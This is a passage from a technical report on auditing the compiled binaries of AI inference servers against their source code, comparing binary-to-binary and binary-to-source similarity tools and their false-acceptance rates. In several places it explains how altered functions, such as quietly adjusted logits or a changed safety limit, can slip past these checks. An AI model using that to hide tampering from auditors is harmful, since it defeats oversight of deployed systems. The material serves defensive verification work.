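| Zeek | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Trex | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| HermesSim | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The first and third columns show that the methods scored higher when the reference build was closer to the deployed binary. When only the compiler version differed, seven of the nine methods reached at least 0.93. When the compiler and optimisation level could differ too, only HermesSim exceeded 0.83. FCatalog uses no machine learning, only fuzzy hashing, which gives similar hashes to similar inputs, yet it did as well as Trex when the compiler was nearly right.

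HermesSim did best almost everywhere but fell to 0.70 on independent implementations. In its worst cases, one contestant had written a program that followed a train from station to station, while others had compared the station numbers. The programs gave the same answers but had very different graphs. Fan and colleagues think Trex did better because it also learns from short records of what functions do when they run. HermesSim's weakness matters little in an audit, and may even help, because a function rewritten from scratch did not come from the audited source and should get a low score.

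The firmware result is more worrying because inference servers also use unusual compilers and specialised code. *EXHIB* reports no results for these servers. HermesSim's 0.99 is encouraging, but several other methods fell far below their standard scores.

A high AUC can also overstate how well a search will work. An AUC of 0.99 means that 1% of non-matching pairs score higher than a matching one on average, so a search through 10,000 candidates would rank an average of 100 wrong functions ahead of the right one. Most functions may still rank first while a few rank very low, and an auditor will have to find those few by hand.

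*EXHIB* also leaves out every function with fewer than five basic blocks. Researchers often do this because small functions contain little to compare and many look alike. An audit has to include them. The four-byte function that adds two numbers has one block, and a function that checks a password or returns a safety limit may have two or three. The scores in the table may not hold for such code. The auditor can compare small functions exactly, operands included, and use their callers to tell similar ones apart. If a small function still has no match, a person can usually read it in a few minutes.

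Fan and colleagues also removed pairs with identical content. With a good reference build, most pairs are likely to be identical, so the auditor's overall results should be much better than those in the table. The table is a better guide to the functions that remain once exact matches are removed.

### Using language models to explain the differences

Language models can help with the remaining functions. Fan and colleagues mention one such system, Co2FuLL, which finds candidates by conventional means and then uses a language model to check them and explain the match. They did not test any methods that use language models, partly because the test programs may have been in the models' training data.

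In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models*, Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025) used language models to look for malicious changes. They took successive versions of six open-source programs and planted ransomware, a remote-access tool or attack software in some of the newer ones. The comparison tool Ghidriff removed the functions that matched exactly. A language model then summarised each remaining function, rated its sensitivity from 0 to 10, and judged from the highest-rated functions whether the update was malicious.

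With GPT-5 mini, 98% of the updates the system flagged as malicious were malicious (its precision), and it caught 64% of the malicious updates (its recall). For the archiving program tar, it caught only 41%. GPT-5 mini was a small model even in 2025, so current models would probably do better. An auditor's task is also easier in one way, because the reference build is the same version as the deployed binary, so there should be no legitimate updates to separate from malicious changes.

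The auditor would have to add a category for changes to the served model's output before the sensitivity rating was useful for a model server. The rating combines scores for five categories, including sensitive actions such as opening network connections and effects such as exposing files or disabling services. The formula gives 0 if the rating model detects no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. A function that quietly adjusts the logits, as in Camargo's proof, could easily score near 0 because it doesn't open a connection or overwrite a file.

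### Which tool to use

A plain comparison tool is the better choice when the auditor has the operator's toolchain or something close to it. It can match identical functions with certainty. For each of the other matches, it reports which rule produced the match, so a person can check it, whereas a learned model gives only a score.

Learned models are useful when the operator used a compiler that the auditor can't obtain, or when different inlining has left hundreds of functions unmatched. HermesSim is the strongest choice on current evidence. In *EXHIB*, it took about 2.8 seconds per 100 functions on the standard dataset, so 50,000 functions would take roughly 23 minutes on similar hardware. The auditor should run it only on functions that the plain tool couldn't match, and check each suggested pair by comparing the two functions' instructions, constants and calls.

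If the list of unmatched functions is very long, rechecking the reference build is usually worthwhile before trying another model. One wrong compiler setting can change thousands of functions at once, and correcting it may make most of them identical.

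## Matching binary functions directly to source functions

Sometimes an auditor has the source code but cannot compile a useful reference build from it. The operator may have used a proprietary compiler, or the build may depend on a machine that nobody else can recreate. The auditor then has to compare the deployed binary directly with the source code. A stripped binary contains registers and addresses instead of the source's names and types, so a tool must first describe both using features that survive compilation, such as strings and calls.

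Miyani's 2016 thesis, *BinPro*, presents a tool for auditors who have already reviewed the source code and need to check a stripped binary built with an unknown compiler. BinPro aims for binary accountability, which requires every function in the binary to match at least one source function. A binary function should match the source function it was honestly compiled from, but not if someone has added a backdoor. People read only the functions that BinPro cannot match, so a false alarm adds to their reading, while a wrongly matched function goes unread.

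### The features BinPro compares

BinPro describes each source function and each binary function by the same six features. Miyani trained a classifier on pairs of functions, half of them true matches, to learn how much weight to give each feature.

| Feature | Weight | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that call this one | 2.93 | Unknown until BinPro has matched some functions |
| Functions that this one calls | 2.93 | Unknown until BinPro has matched some functions |
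| Text strings | 1.47 | Compilers rarely change them; 55% of functions use at least one |
| Number of arguments | 0.93 | BinPro reads it correctly from the binary only 64% of the time |
| Integer constants | 0.63 | Leaves out 0, 1 and −1, which are too common to help |
| Library calls | 0.28 | Many functions call the same library routines |

The table omits the shape of the control-flow graph because optimisation changes it too much. The thesis used the number of branches only to break ties. Miyani, Huang and Lie later trained a weight for the number of branches, got 0.0002, and dropped the feature.

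Because inlining breaks one-to-one matching, BinPro uses a second classifier, a decision tree, to predict which functions the compiler inlined. The tree uses how the source declares a function, for example whether it is private to its file, and whether the function calls itself. When the tree predicts that a function was inlined, BinPro copies that function's features to its caller, but keeps the original function as a candidate in case the prediction is wrong.

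Miyani trained this classifier on programs compiled with GCC and tested it on programs compiled with Intel's compiler. It recognised 78% of the inlined functions and wrongly predicted inlining for 17% of the others. These results are better than one might expect from a tree that doesn't use a function's size, the main factor in LLVM's decision.

### Pairing all the functions at once

BinPro scores how much a source function and a binary function differ on each feature, from 0 (the same) to 1 (nothing in common). For strings, let S be the set in the source function and B the set in the binary function. If every string in B is also in S, the score is the fraction of S that is missing from B. Otherwise, it is the fraction of B that is missing from S. BinPro multiplies each score by the feature's weight and adds up the results, so a low total means a good match.

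Suppose a model server has two source functions, load_model and load_config. The first uses six strings and takes two arguments. The second uses three strings, two of which also occur in load_model, and takes three arguments. The stripped binary has two functions, F1 and F2. F1 has all six strings of load_model and takes two arguments. F2 is really load_config, but the compiler has removed the string that only load_config used, and BinPro has counted two arguments instead of three. If the other features don't distinguish the pairs, the totals are:

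| | load_model | load_config |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 4/6 × 1.47 + 0.93 = 1.91 |
| F2 | 4/6 × 1.47 = 0.98 | 1/3 × 1.47 + 0.93 = 1.42 |

The best candidate for both F1 and F2 is load_model. BinPro resolves this conflict with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. Pairing F1 with load_model and F2 with load_config gives a total of 0 + 1.42 = 1.42, while the opposite pairing gives 1.91 + 0.98 = 2.89. BinPro therefore selects the first pairing, which is correct even though F2 alone matches load_model more closely than load_config.

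BinPro then repeats the calculation using the callers and callees it has matched. Suppose it has matched a third function, init, which calls load_config but not load_model, and the binary version of init calls F2. The caller feature now adds nothing to the total for F2 and load_config, but it adds 2.93 to the total for F2 and load_model, raising it to 3.91. BinPro would now match F2 to load_config even without considering F1. Each new match can settle others in this way, and BinPro continues until nothing changes.

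Some binary functions still match several source functions equally well, and others have nothing in common with any source function. BinPro leaves both kinds for a person to read.

### The strict check

A low total does not show that a function is free of additions. An added string carries a slightly smaller penalty than a missing one (1/4 rather than 1/3 for a function with three strings). BinPro detects additions in a separate step, which compares the strings, integers, library calls and called functions of every matched pair. If the binary function has something extra, BinPro looks for it in the functions that the source function calls, and in the functions those call, because the compiler may have inlined one of them unexpectedly. If BinPro doesn't find it there, it marks the function as suspicious.

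The check tolerates some small differences that optimisation often causes. The auditor can also list harmless substitutions, such as the compiler replacing printf with the simpler puts, and run BinPro again.

Miyani tried strict matching from the start and found that very few functions matched. This left BinPro with too few known callers and callees to identify the rest.

Miyani tested BinPro on ten applications, including the Apache web server and OpenSSH, compiled with GCC at -O2 and -O3 and with Intel's compiler at -O3. On average it matched 76.5% of the binary functions, 74% to the correct source function and 2.5% to the wrong one.

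The wrong matches are more worrying than the missing ones. Miyani found that the features of the wrong source function usually agreed completely with those of the binary function, so the strict check did not reject these matches. The thesis attributes some of the other errors to the Hungarian algorithm, which it describes as giving non-optimal pairings, but the standard algorithm does find the pairing with the lowest total. A more likely explanation is that this pairing is not always the true one.

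Miyani tested BinPro on four published backdoors, from ProFTPD, Apache, Dropbear and Juniper's ScreenOS, recreating those whose binaries were unavailable. Miyani then designed seven more kinds of backdoor to get past BinPro and inserted them into three programs. BinPro flagged every function containing a tested backdoor. This is a good result for such an old and simple method, but the same person designed the tool and the attacks on it, and Miyani acknowledges in the thesis that some small insertions would go undetected. An accounted-for function is therefore one in which BinPro found no unexplained string, constant or call. If the supplier may be dishonest, that doesn't prove to an auditor that the function is clean.

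### Recognising the program instead of the backdoor

The 2017 paper, also called *BinPro*, uses the same matching without the strict check to find out which program a binary came from. Its similarity score is the percentage of binary functions that have a unique best match in the source.

Miyani, Huang and Lie tested 18 applications and libraries. When they compared binaries with their own source, the scores ranged from 59% to 96%, with an average of 81%. They also made 24 comparisons between programs with similar purposes, such as three cryptographic libraries, which scored from 10% to 43%, with an average of 25%. The lowest score for a binary compared with its own source was for zlib, a compression library with only 127 functions, many of them too simple to tell apart.

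On average, BinPro matched 79.2% of functions correctly and 1.9% wrongly. Another 16.6% fitted several source functions equally well, and the right one was always among them in the cases the researchers examined.

Altering one function would hardly change the score. The largest program tested, the name server Bind, has 4,764 functions, so replacing one would change its score by about 0.02 percentage points. Bind also took almost five hours to analyse. The researchers attribute most of the running time to loading call graphs on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, so a modern server would be faster. However, the Hungarian algorithm's running time can grow with the cube of the number of functions.

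### Looking for reused libraries

Later tools were built for a different problem, identifying the open-source libraries in a binary. A company that buys software may want this information because a library may have known flaws or licence conditions. An auditor can use it to check the operator's list of dependencies. Such a tool has to search the source of thousands of libraries for the functions in the binary.

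B2SFinder, published in 2019, looks for features that compilation usually preserves, such as strings, and combines the evidence from different kinds of feature. This approach causes many false alarms in a large collection of libraries, because different libraries can contain the same strings. For example, the error message "407 Proxy Authentication Required" occurs in more than 50 of the libraries collected for *BinaryAI* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2024).

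Jiang and colleagues built BinaryAI, which first decompiles the binary, turning its machine code back into rough C-like code. A language model with 410 million parameters then converts each decompiled function into a vector, and BinaryAI retrieves the source functions with the most similar vectors. The team trained the model on about 10 million pairs of source and binary functions.

The second stage uses the order of functions in the binary. The linker places object files one after another, so functions from the same source file tend to stay together. If ten neighbouring binary functions all have candidates in the same source file, that file is probably the right one for all of them. BinaryAI looks for the longest such runs and then uses calls between functions to choose among the remaining candidates.

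Jiang and colleagues searched for 23,529 binary functions among 56 million source functions. The language model alone ranked the right one first 22.73% of the time. BinaryAI raised this to 66.90% by applying its second stage to the model's 100 best candidates. The older methods hardly worked at this scale, with 2.60% for BinPro's features and 3.67% for B2SFinder's. BinPro was designed to compare a binary with the source of one program, so the test is a poor measure of its value in an audit. The test does show how much easier matching is when the auditor knows which source to search.

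For finding whole libraries, the researchers used 150 binaries that contained 1,045 library components in total.

| Tool | Correct reports | False reports | Components missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2SFinder | 574 | 1,232 | 471 |
| BinaryAI | 679 | 112 | 366 |

BinaryAI's precision was 85.84% and its recall 64.98%. Most of the libraries it missed contributed only a few functions to the binary. An auditor can therefore take it seriously when BinaryAI reports a library missing from the operator's list, but the list may still be incomplete if BinaryAI reports none.

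BinaryAI reports a library if more than 1% of the library's functions have a match in the binary. This threshold is sensible for detecting reuse, but nearly 99% of the functions could be missing or different. BinaryAI can also match a function to a near-copy. In a test on 15 binaries, 81.63% of the function matches from the second stage were exactly right. The figure rose to 95.86% when the researchers also accepted functions that became identical after they removed minor differences. Such differences do not matter for finding libraries, but an auditor cannot assume that they are harmless, because one version of a function may have a flaw that the next version fixes.

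### SBridge and its tied answers

*SBridge* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) returned to the search for single functions. It decompiles the binary and divides each function into "control blocks". A block can be a loop, a string, a call, or a condition and the code that depends on it. SBridge scores a binary function by the share of the source function's blocks that it contains. It lowers the score if the binary function is much longer than the source function, unless the calls suggest that the compiler inlined something.

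An example from the paper shows how SBridge can match code that has been rewritten. The compiler and decompiler turn the source condition "a >= 15" into "14 < a", which means the same for whole numbers. SBridge lists four features for each version. Three agree, including the use of a parameter and the type of comparison, and only the numbers 15 and 14 differ, so the cosine similarity is 3/4 = 0.75. The code under the two conditions has identical features and scores 1. The average for the block is therefore 0.875, above the 0.7 threshold for a match.

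By the same arithmetic, a binary with the limit changed from 15 to 50 would also score 0.875. SBridge treats the limit as one feature among several, which helps it find the function but makes it poor at detecting altered limits.

Yang, Lee and colleagues compiled each of 122 programs from two packages of small Linux utilities in 32 ways, producing 3,904 binaries. They reported that SBridge ranked the right function first in 75.13% of searches, compared with 43.31% for BinaryAI, which they had adapted to search in the opposite direction.

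Yang, Luo and Li (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Behavioral Containment* and found serious faults in the evaluation. Their first run gave 75.27%, so they had evidently run the tool correctly. But the evaluation had left out the 6,236 of 32,008 searches in stripped binaries for which SBridge returned no answer, mostly because its source parser failed on common kinds of declaration. The evaluation had also counted an answer as correct whenever the right function tied for first place. In one search, 185 of the 534 candidates were tied.

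| Searches in stripped binaries | Right function first |
|---|---|
| SBridge, as originally counted | 71.23% |
| SBridge, with unanswered searches as misses | 57.35% |
| SBridge, with ties as misses too | 45.69% |
| SBIND, with unanswered searches and ties as misses | 77.87% |

The original figure of 75.13% was higher still because it included binaries with their symbols, where most functions can be found by name. Yang, Luo and Li had a stake in the result because SBIND is their competing tool, but they reported the faults to SBridge's developers, who acknowledged them. The stricter count is also more useful to an auditor, who gains little from a list of 185 equally good candidates.

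### SBIND's test of ordered operations

SBridge ignores the order of the blocks in a function. SBIND uses that order, on the principle that a compiler may change how a function does its work but mostly keeps the sequence of operations. It also allows for inlining by asking only whether the binary function contains the source function's operations. The binary function may contain others as well. Yang, Luo and Li call this behavioural containment. The test has five steps:

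1. SBIND decompiles the binary and reads the source and the decompiled code with the same parser.
2. For each point where a function can end, it keeps the longest route from the start to that point as an ordered list of operations, called a path.
3. It rewrites the operations in a common form. For example, reading a named field and reading from a calculated address both become "memory read", and all calls to unnamed internal functions become the same generic call.
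4. It looks for the operations of each source path, in the same order, in the paths of each binary function.
5. It adjusts the scores according to which functions call each other.

The fourth step gives more weight to rare operations. In the XML library libxml2, for instance, a return has a weight of 1.00 and a call to xmlFreeNodeList has a weight of 7.07. SBIND adds the weights of the source operations that it finds in order, subtracts a tenth of the weight of any extra binary operations in between, and divides the result by the total weight of the source path.

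Suppose a source path consists of a comparison, a memory read, a call to strcmp and a return, with weights of 1, 1, 6 and 1. The total is 9. Three binary paths would score as follows:

| Binary path | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The same four operations in order, with one extra operation of weight 2 among them | (9 − 0.2) / 9 | 0.98 |
| The same four, but with the call before the memory read | (8 − 0.1) / 9 | 0.88 |
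| Only the comparison, the memory read and the return | 3 / 9 | 0.33 |

In the second path, SBIND can match either the call or the memory read in order, but not both, so it keeps the call, which scores higher. Operations before the first match or after the last one don't lower the score, so SBIND can find a function that the compiler has inlined into a much larger one. A separate, mild penalty for long paths keeps large unrelated functions from matching everything by chance.

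A case from libxml2 illustrates typical scores. The function xmlFreeEntity releases the memory of an XML entity, a named piece of content. Its longer source path has 68 operations after rewriting, and SBIND found 49 of them, in order, in the correct binary function. That function's final score was only 0.62, but the best of the other 2,329 candidates scored 0.45.

Yang, Luo and Li also tested simpler versions of the method. When they compared functions as unordered sets of operations and penalised extra operations, the right function came first in 58.80% of all searches but in only 6.90% of those for inlined functions. Removing the penalty raised the figure for inlined functions to 47.76%. Matching operations in order then added about 7 percentage points to the overall result.

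The full system ranked the right function first in 77.87% of the 32,008 searches and among the top five in 87.31%. Results were almost the same for programs compiled with GCC and Clang, but accuracy fell from 89.25% at -O0 to 66.42% at -O2. An auditor should expect something closer to the -O2 figure, because servers that need to be fast are not compiled at -O0.

Inlined functions remain the hardest to match. Among those for which SBridge gave an answer, SBIND ranked the right function first 49.23% of the time and SBridge 28.03%. Of SBIND's 7,083 misses across all searches, 2,652 were inlined functions without a separate copy and 1,467 were very small functions. In another 1,135 cases, the disassembly missed the function or SBIND failed to extract its paths.

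### Telling vulnerable code from patched code

Yang, Luo and Li also tested whether SBIND could distinguish two versions of the same function. They took 26 publicly known vulnerabilities in four programs, including OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg, and compiled the vulnerable and patched versions in several ways. This gave 208 stripped test cases, half of them vulnerable. For each case, they gave SBIND the source code of both versions and tested whether it matched the binary to the correct one.

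SBIND first finds the function and then considers only the paths that pass through lines changed by the patch. In xmlFreeEntity, the patch removes five of six checks of memory ownership. Two paths exist only in the vulnerable source and one only in the patched source, and SBIND looks for all three in the binary. If paths from both versions match the same binary path, SBIND keeps the better match. It gave the right answer for this function in all eight stripped binaries.

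The overall result was much less convincing:

| | SBIND | SBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable cases recognised, of 104 | 66 | 44 |
| Patched cases wrongly called vulnerable, of 104 | 18 | 26 |
| Precision | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| F1 score | 0.70 | 0.51 |

An F1 score of 0.70 is only slightly better than the 0.67 a tool would get by always answering "vulnerable". Half of the cases were vulnerable, so such a tool would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The number of correct answers is a fairer measure. SBIND got 152 of 208 cases right, or 73%, where guessing would get about 50%. Results varied by program. SBIND was right in 52 of 64 OpenSSL cases, but it recognised only 4 of the 24 vulnerable FFmpeg binaries.

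The test gave SBIND help that an auditor would not have. The researchers knew the true address of each function, and they classified a case as patched if SBIND had chosen the wrong function. SBIND chose the right one in 158 cases, so they automatically classified the other 50 as patched, which was correct for any that really were patched. In an audit, nobody would know that SBIND had chosen the wrong function, so it would compare that function with both versions of the source.

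### Why finding a function is easier than showing that it is unchanged

A search succeeds if the right function scores higher than the others. xmlFreeEntity ranked first with a score of only 0.62, even though SBIND did not find 19 of its 68 source operations. The matching binary path also had 58 extra operations among the ones that matched. Nobody had tampered with this binary, so these differences all came from compilation and decompilation. To show that the function was unchanged, an auditor would have to explain every difference.

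A small patch may change only a few operations, and the differences that compilation causes can easily hide it. Yang, Lee and colleagues blame small patches for many of SBridge's false alarms in a similar test. An audit is harder still, because the auditor has the source of only the clean version and does not know what an altered one would look like. SBIND was given the source of both possible versions and only had to choose the closer one.

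Some of the choices that make SBIND good at searching also limit its use as a check. It tolerates extra operations because inlining adds them, but a backdoor adds operations too. The paths it keeps cover only 76.0% of the operations in the binary functions, so it doesn't examine the rest when it searches. Yang, Luo and Li also point out that containment cannot show that a path is absent.

SBridge and SBIND start from a source function and look for it in the binary, so they would never search for a function that exists only in the binary. Binary accountability means tracing each function in the binary back to its origin. An auditor who uses SBIND should therefore search for every source function, then list the binary functions that no search selected. Some of these will be compiler helpers or disassembly errors, but the list should also include any function that somebody added, unless a search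 selected it by mistake.

The auditor can then compare each matched pair more strictly, as BinPro does, and look for strings, constants and calls that occur only in the binary. A person should read the source and decompiled code side by side for the most important functions, such as those that choose tokens or open network connections. If SBIND's first choice looks wrong, the next four are worth checking, because at -O2 the right function was among the top five in 79.37% of searches.

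Searching for every function in a large program could take days. In FFmpeg binaries with 17,000 to 19,000 candidate functions, a typical search took about a minute, after roughly 20 minutes to load the binary. At that rate, 15,000 searches run one after another would take about 11 days. The source functions in that test were fairly large, though, and an auditor could divide the work among several machines.

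These tools also need more from the operator than the source files. BinPro relied on the build scripts to find header files and settings. SBridge and SBIND first run the source through the preprocessor, the part of the compiler that expands macros and includes header files. This lets them work from the same code as the rest of the compiler, so a macro like Huawei's, which turned a "safe" copying function into an ordinary one, would already be expanded. But an auditor with the wrong settings may be comparing the binary with code that the operator never compiled.

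None of the tests included an inference server. SBIND was tested only on C programs, and most of the functions came from small command-line tools. llama.cpp and vLLM's compiled extensions are largely C++, and C++ templates can produce many similar functions from one piece of source. BinPro, SBridge and SBIND have no parser for Rust, so they cannot check vLLM's Rust frontend. For a C++ server, an auditor could sensibly start with a trial on a binary whose source they already know. They can compile any version of the server with any available compiler, keep the symbols as an answer key, strip a copy and count how many functions the tool matches correctly.

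## What a similarity score does and does not establish

A matching tool outputs pairs of functions, a score for each pair and a list of unmatched functions. The auditor must then decide what to accept, read and report. Suppose the auditor has a stripped server library of 20,000 functions and can't obtain the operator's compiler. Suppose also that the auditor uses Miyani's tool, BinPro, and it does as well as it did on the ten applications in the thesis.

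### A library of 20,000 functions

At the rates reported in *BinPro*, the tool would match 15,300 of the 20,000 functions (76.5%) and leave 4,700 for people to inspect. About 500 of the matches would be wrong, and the output would not show which ones.

Reading the 4,700 functions at ten minutes each would take one person 783 hours, or about 20 weeks. The real total may be lower, since many functions fail to match only because they are too simple to have distinctive features, and these are quick to read. Miyani writes in the thesis that BinPro saves about a quarter of the auditing work, but it matches about three quarters of the functions, so Miyani probably meant that a quarter of the work remains.

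The auditor could also check a random sample of the matched pairs. A sample of 100 would contain about three wrong matches, enough to roughly estimate the error rate. But it would have less than a 1% chance of including any particular function, so if only one function had been altered, the auditor would almost certainly miss it.

The overall similarity score is even less useful for this purpose. One altered function in 20,000 can change it by at most 0.005 percentage points. In the 2017 *BinPro* paper, changing the compiler or optimisation level moved the score by 4.0 points on average, as much as 800 functions in this library losing their matches would. The largest change, 9.4 points, is equivalent to 1,880 functions. If the altered function still resembles its original source function more than any other, it keeps its match and the score does not change.

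### Ranking a function first and accepting it as unchanged

Researchers usually report how often a tool ranks the right function first. An auditor needs a different number, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of altered functions that the method would accept as unchanged. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody altered the library, and the library then passes the check. If the method accepts 10% of altered functions, the chance of an alteration falls to about 0.1%. If it accepts 90%, the chance falls only to 0.9%, and the check has achieved very little. (Both figures assume that an unaltered library always passes in the end.)

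A tool can be very good at ranking and still accept most altered functions. *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques* (2025) describes a search for copies of 54 vulnerable functions among about 3.7 million functions. The researchers examined by hand 500 of the best tool's results that were correctly matched to their source functions, and only 280 were vulnerable. The others could be, for example, patched copies or versions older than the flaw.

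A high similarity score does not establish whether a function has been patched, partly because of how researchers train the models. *Locate, Then Reason* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) explains that a model trained to give similar vectors to different builds of one function also gives similar vectors to a patched function and its vulnerable predecessor. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) found the same effect in source code, where vulnerable and patched versions typically had a similarity of 0.97 to 0.99. *A Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Engine for Compilation-Free Patch Presence Testing* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tested whether CLAP, a similarity model for binaries, could detect patches, and CLAP classified nearly all functions as vulnerable.

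Fan and colleagues used AUC to compare nine methods, but a high AUC doesn't establish that a method can distinguish an altered function from a faithful one. *Understanding the AI-powered Binary Code Similarity Detection* (2024) points out that two unrelated functions chosen at random usually have a low similarity score, so it is easy to find a threshold that separates them from true pairs. An auditor's problem is harder, because the altered function is related to the source and may differ from it by a single condition.

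A stricter similarity threshold doesn't reliably separate altered functions from unaltered ones. Suppose that in a library of 20,000 functions, differences in compilation give 5% of the unaltered functions a score below 0.90, while a function with one altered limit scores 0.98. A threshold of 0.90 would cause about 1,000 false alarms and still accept the altered function. A threshold of 0.99 would catch it, but might also reject half the library. It is better to use the score only to pair each deployed function with its likely counterpart in the audited code, and to accept the match only if every remaining difference in instructions, constants and calls has an explanation.

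An auditor can estimate the false acceptance rate for a particular server by making a few hundred small changes to a copy of the source, compiling it and counting how many of the changed functions the method accepts. If it accepts none out of 300, the true rate is probably below 1%, since dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit at 95% confidence when there are no false acceptances. The estimate applies only to changes like the ones tested, so the tests should include altered constants, missing checks and missing log entries as well as added calls.

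### How many false alarms come with one real change

Let N be the number of functions and k the number that somebody altered. Let d be the share of altered functions that the method flags, and f the share of unaltered functions that it flags. Then:

false alarms per real change found = f × (N − k) / (d × k)

The table applies this to the example library, assuming that one function was altered, that each flagged function takes ten minutes to read, and that the method always flags the altered function. The last assumption is optimistic.

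| Unaltered functions flagged | False alarms | Chance that a flagged function is the altered one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5% (BinPro's rate) | 4,700 | 0.02% | 783 hours |
| 1% | 200 | 0.5% | 33 hours |
| 0.1% | 20 | 5% | 3.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 2 | 33% | 30 minutes |

The lower three rates are illustrations. An auditor with the operator's compiler is much more likely to reach them than one who must match the binary directly to source.

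*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) illustrates the problem with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who have the disease test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people, so only about 1% of positive results are correct. The altered function in the example is half as common as this disease.

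The table also assumes that somebody altered the library. If only one release in 100 contains an altered function, the auditor will investigate 100 times as many false alarms for each real change. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that is 2,000 false alarms and about 333 hours of reading. Many of them will recur from one release to the next, so keeping a record of explained differences will save much of this time.

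AI agents that judge whole binaries have the same difficulty. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, planted backdoors in open-source servers and gave agents the stripped binaries without the source. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors. In 28% of tests on clean binaries, the models reported problems that did not exist. At these rates, an auditor who checked 1,000 releases, one of which had a backdoor, would get about 280 false reports and have a roughly even chance of finding the backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues think practical use requires a false positive rate below 0.001%.

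Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists in its results table a version of GPT-5.2 that found 46% of the backdoors with no false reports. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks, far too few to establish a false-report rate as low as 0.001%. The tested models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and current ones would probably find more backdoors.

An auditor also has the source code, which the agents did not. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the planted code that ran shell commands but mistook it for the server's normal way of running scripts. The original source of the altered function contains no call that runs shell commands, so comparing it with the binary would have exposed the planted code.

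### Dealing with the functions that remain

Many of the 4,700 unmatched functions have an ordinary explanation, and one explanation often covers hundreds of them, so the auditor should not start by reading the functions one by one.

The most productive step is usually to rebuild again with settings closer to the operator's. Even if the exact compiler is unavailable, a nearby version may produce many identical functions. Comparing functions exactly can also correct some of the 500 wrong matches among the 15,300 matched functions.

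The auditor can then add to BinPro's list of harmless differences and run the tool again. The 2017 version ignored 19 helper functions that compilers add. Neither version listed the strings that compilers insert, because these depend on details such as the compilation date. Each entry should be narrow, since a rule that allowed any new string would also allow a secret password.

What is left should be sorted by what the functions can reach:

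| Access | What an altered function could do | Where to look in a stripped binary |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Send users' prompts elsewhere or accept hidden commands | Calls to imported networking functions, and code that reads requests |
| Files | Read private data or load a different configuration | Calls to imported functions that open or read files |
| Logging | Leave requests out of the record, or record too much | Code that uses the text of log messages |
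| Sampling | Make some tokens more or less likely | Code that runs between the model's output and the choice of a token |
| Weights | Load another model or change its numbers | Code that reads the weight files or converts their format |

Sampling is easy to overlook because it is ordinary arithmetic. The auditor should also follow the call graph for a few steps, since a function that opens no connection itself may pass data to one that does. Grabowski and colleagues found that agents often failed because they didn't set priorities like these. They decompiled functions at random or searched for obvious keywords, and some spent all their effort on legitimate libraries.

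The operator can explain many of the remaining differences, but the auditor should ask for testable explanations. If the operator attributes 600 differences to one optimisation setting, the auditor can compile the source with and without it and see whether the same functions change. If an explanation can't be tested, the functions it covers should stay on the list.

People then read the rest. They need to be careful with the names and types in decompiled code, because the decompiler has often guessed them. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Ghidra used the wrong definition of a certificate's data structure and labelled the serial number as part of the signature. A language model relied on the labels and rejected the correct function. When it used the assembly code instead, it identified the function by the positions of the data in memory. A reader who finds a suspicious difference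 in decompiled code should check the assembly before reporting it.

### Testing for one known difference

Sometimes the auditor knows exactly what difference to look for. A patch-presence test, for example, checks whether a binary contains a particular security fix. It compares the binary with two references, one with the fix and one without, focusing on the code that differs between the two references.

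*PS3* (2023) credits Zhang and colleagues with the idea. *Fine-Grained 1-Day Vulnerability Detection in Binaries via Patch Code Localization* (2025) describes two early tools. Fiber links the changed source lines to machine instructions and searches the binary for them, while BinXRay compares sequences of changed blocks. PS3's developers found that existing methods worked only when the references and the binary were compiled with the same settings. PS3 and a later tool, React, instead compare what the code calculates, using symbols in place of actual values.

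Newer tools also use language models. SyLares, from Li and colleagues, works without compiled references. A language model finds the relevant lines in the decompiled code and translates them into logical formulas, and a solver compares these with formulas for the patched and unpatched source. In one OpenSSL patch, the developers changed a version check from "at least" to "exactly equal to". In the decompiled code, the new check appeared as an exclusive-or with 771, which gives zero only when the version number is exactly 771. SyLares has to match this operation to the equality check in the source.

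SyLares had an average F1 score across optimisation levels of 0.83 in its best configuration and 0.74 to 0.78 in four others. The solver reached a verdict in all 4,480 test cases, but a verdict can be wrong if the language model chose the wrong lines or mistranslated them. With equal numbers of patched and unpatched functions, the precision and recall behind the 0.83 score imply that SyLares accepted about 18% of the unpatched functions as patched.

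PatchAlign, from Wang and colleagues, did much better in a different test. It divides each function into overlapping pieces, so it can find patched code that the compiler has inlined into a larger function. It ranks the candidates by their instructions, callers and callees, and a language model then rejects the unrelated ones and compares the right one with both references. One patch in the test, for the network tool tcpdump, only raised two length checks from 8 bytes to 12, and the affected function no longer existed as a separate function in the optimised binary.

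Wang and colleagues' test covered 62 vulnerabilities in four open-source projects. They built 496 optimised binaries, half of them unpatched, and compared them with unoptimised references.

| Method | Correct | Unpatched binaries accepted as patched, of 248 | Patched binaries reported as unpatched, of 248 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS3, with help for inlined functions | 70.0% | 70 | 79 |
| React | 74.6% | 71 | 55 |
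| React, with PatchAlign's search | 76.0% | 19 | 100 |
| PatchAlign, using assembly code | 94.0% | 16 | 14 |
| PatchAlign, using decompiled code | 97.2% | 9 | 5 |

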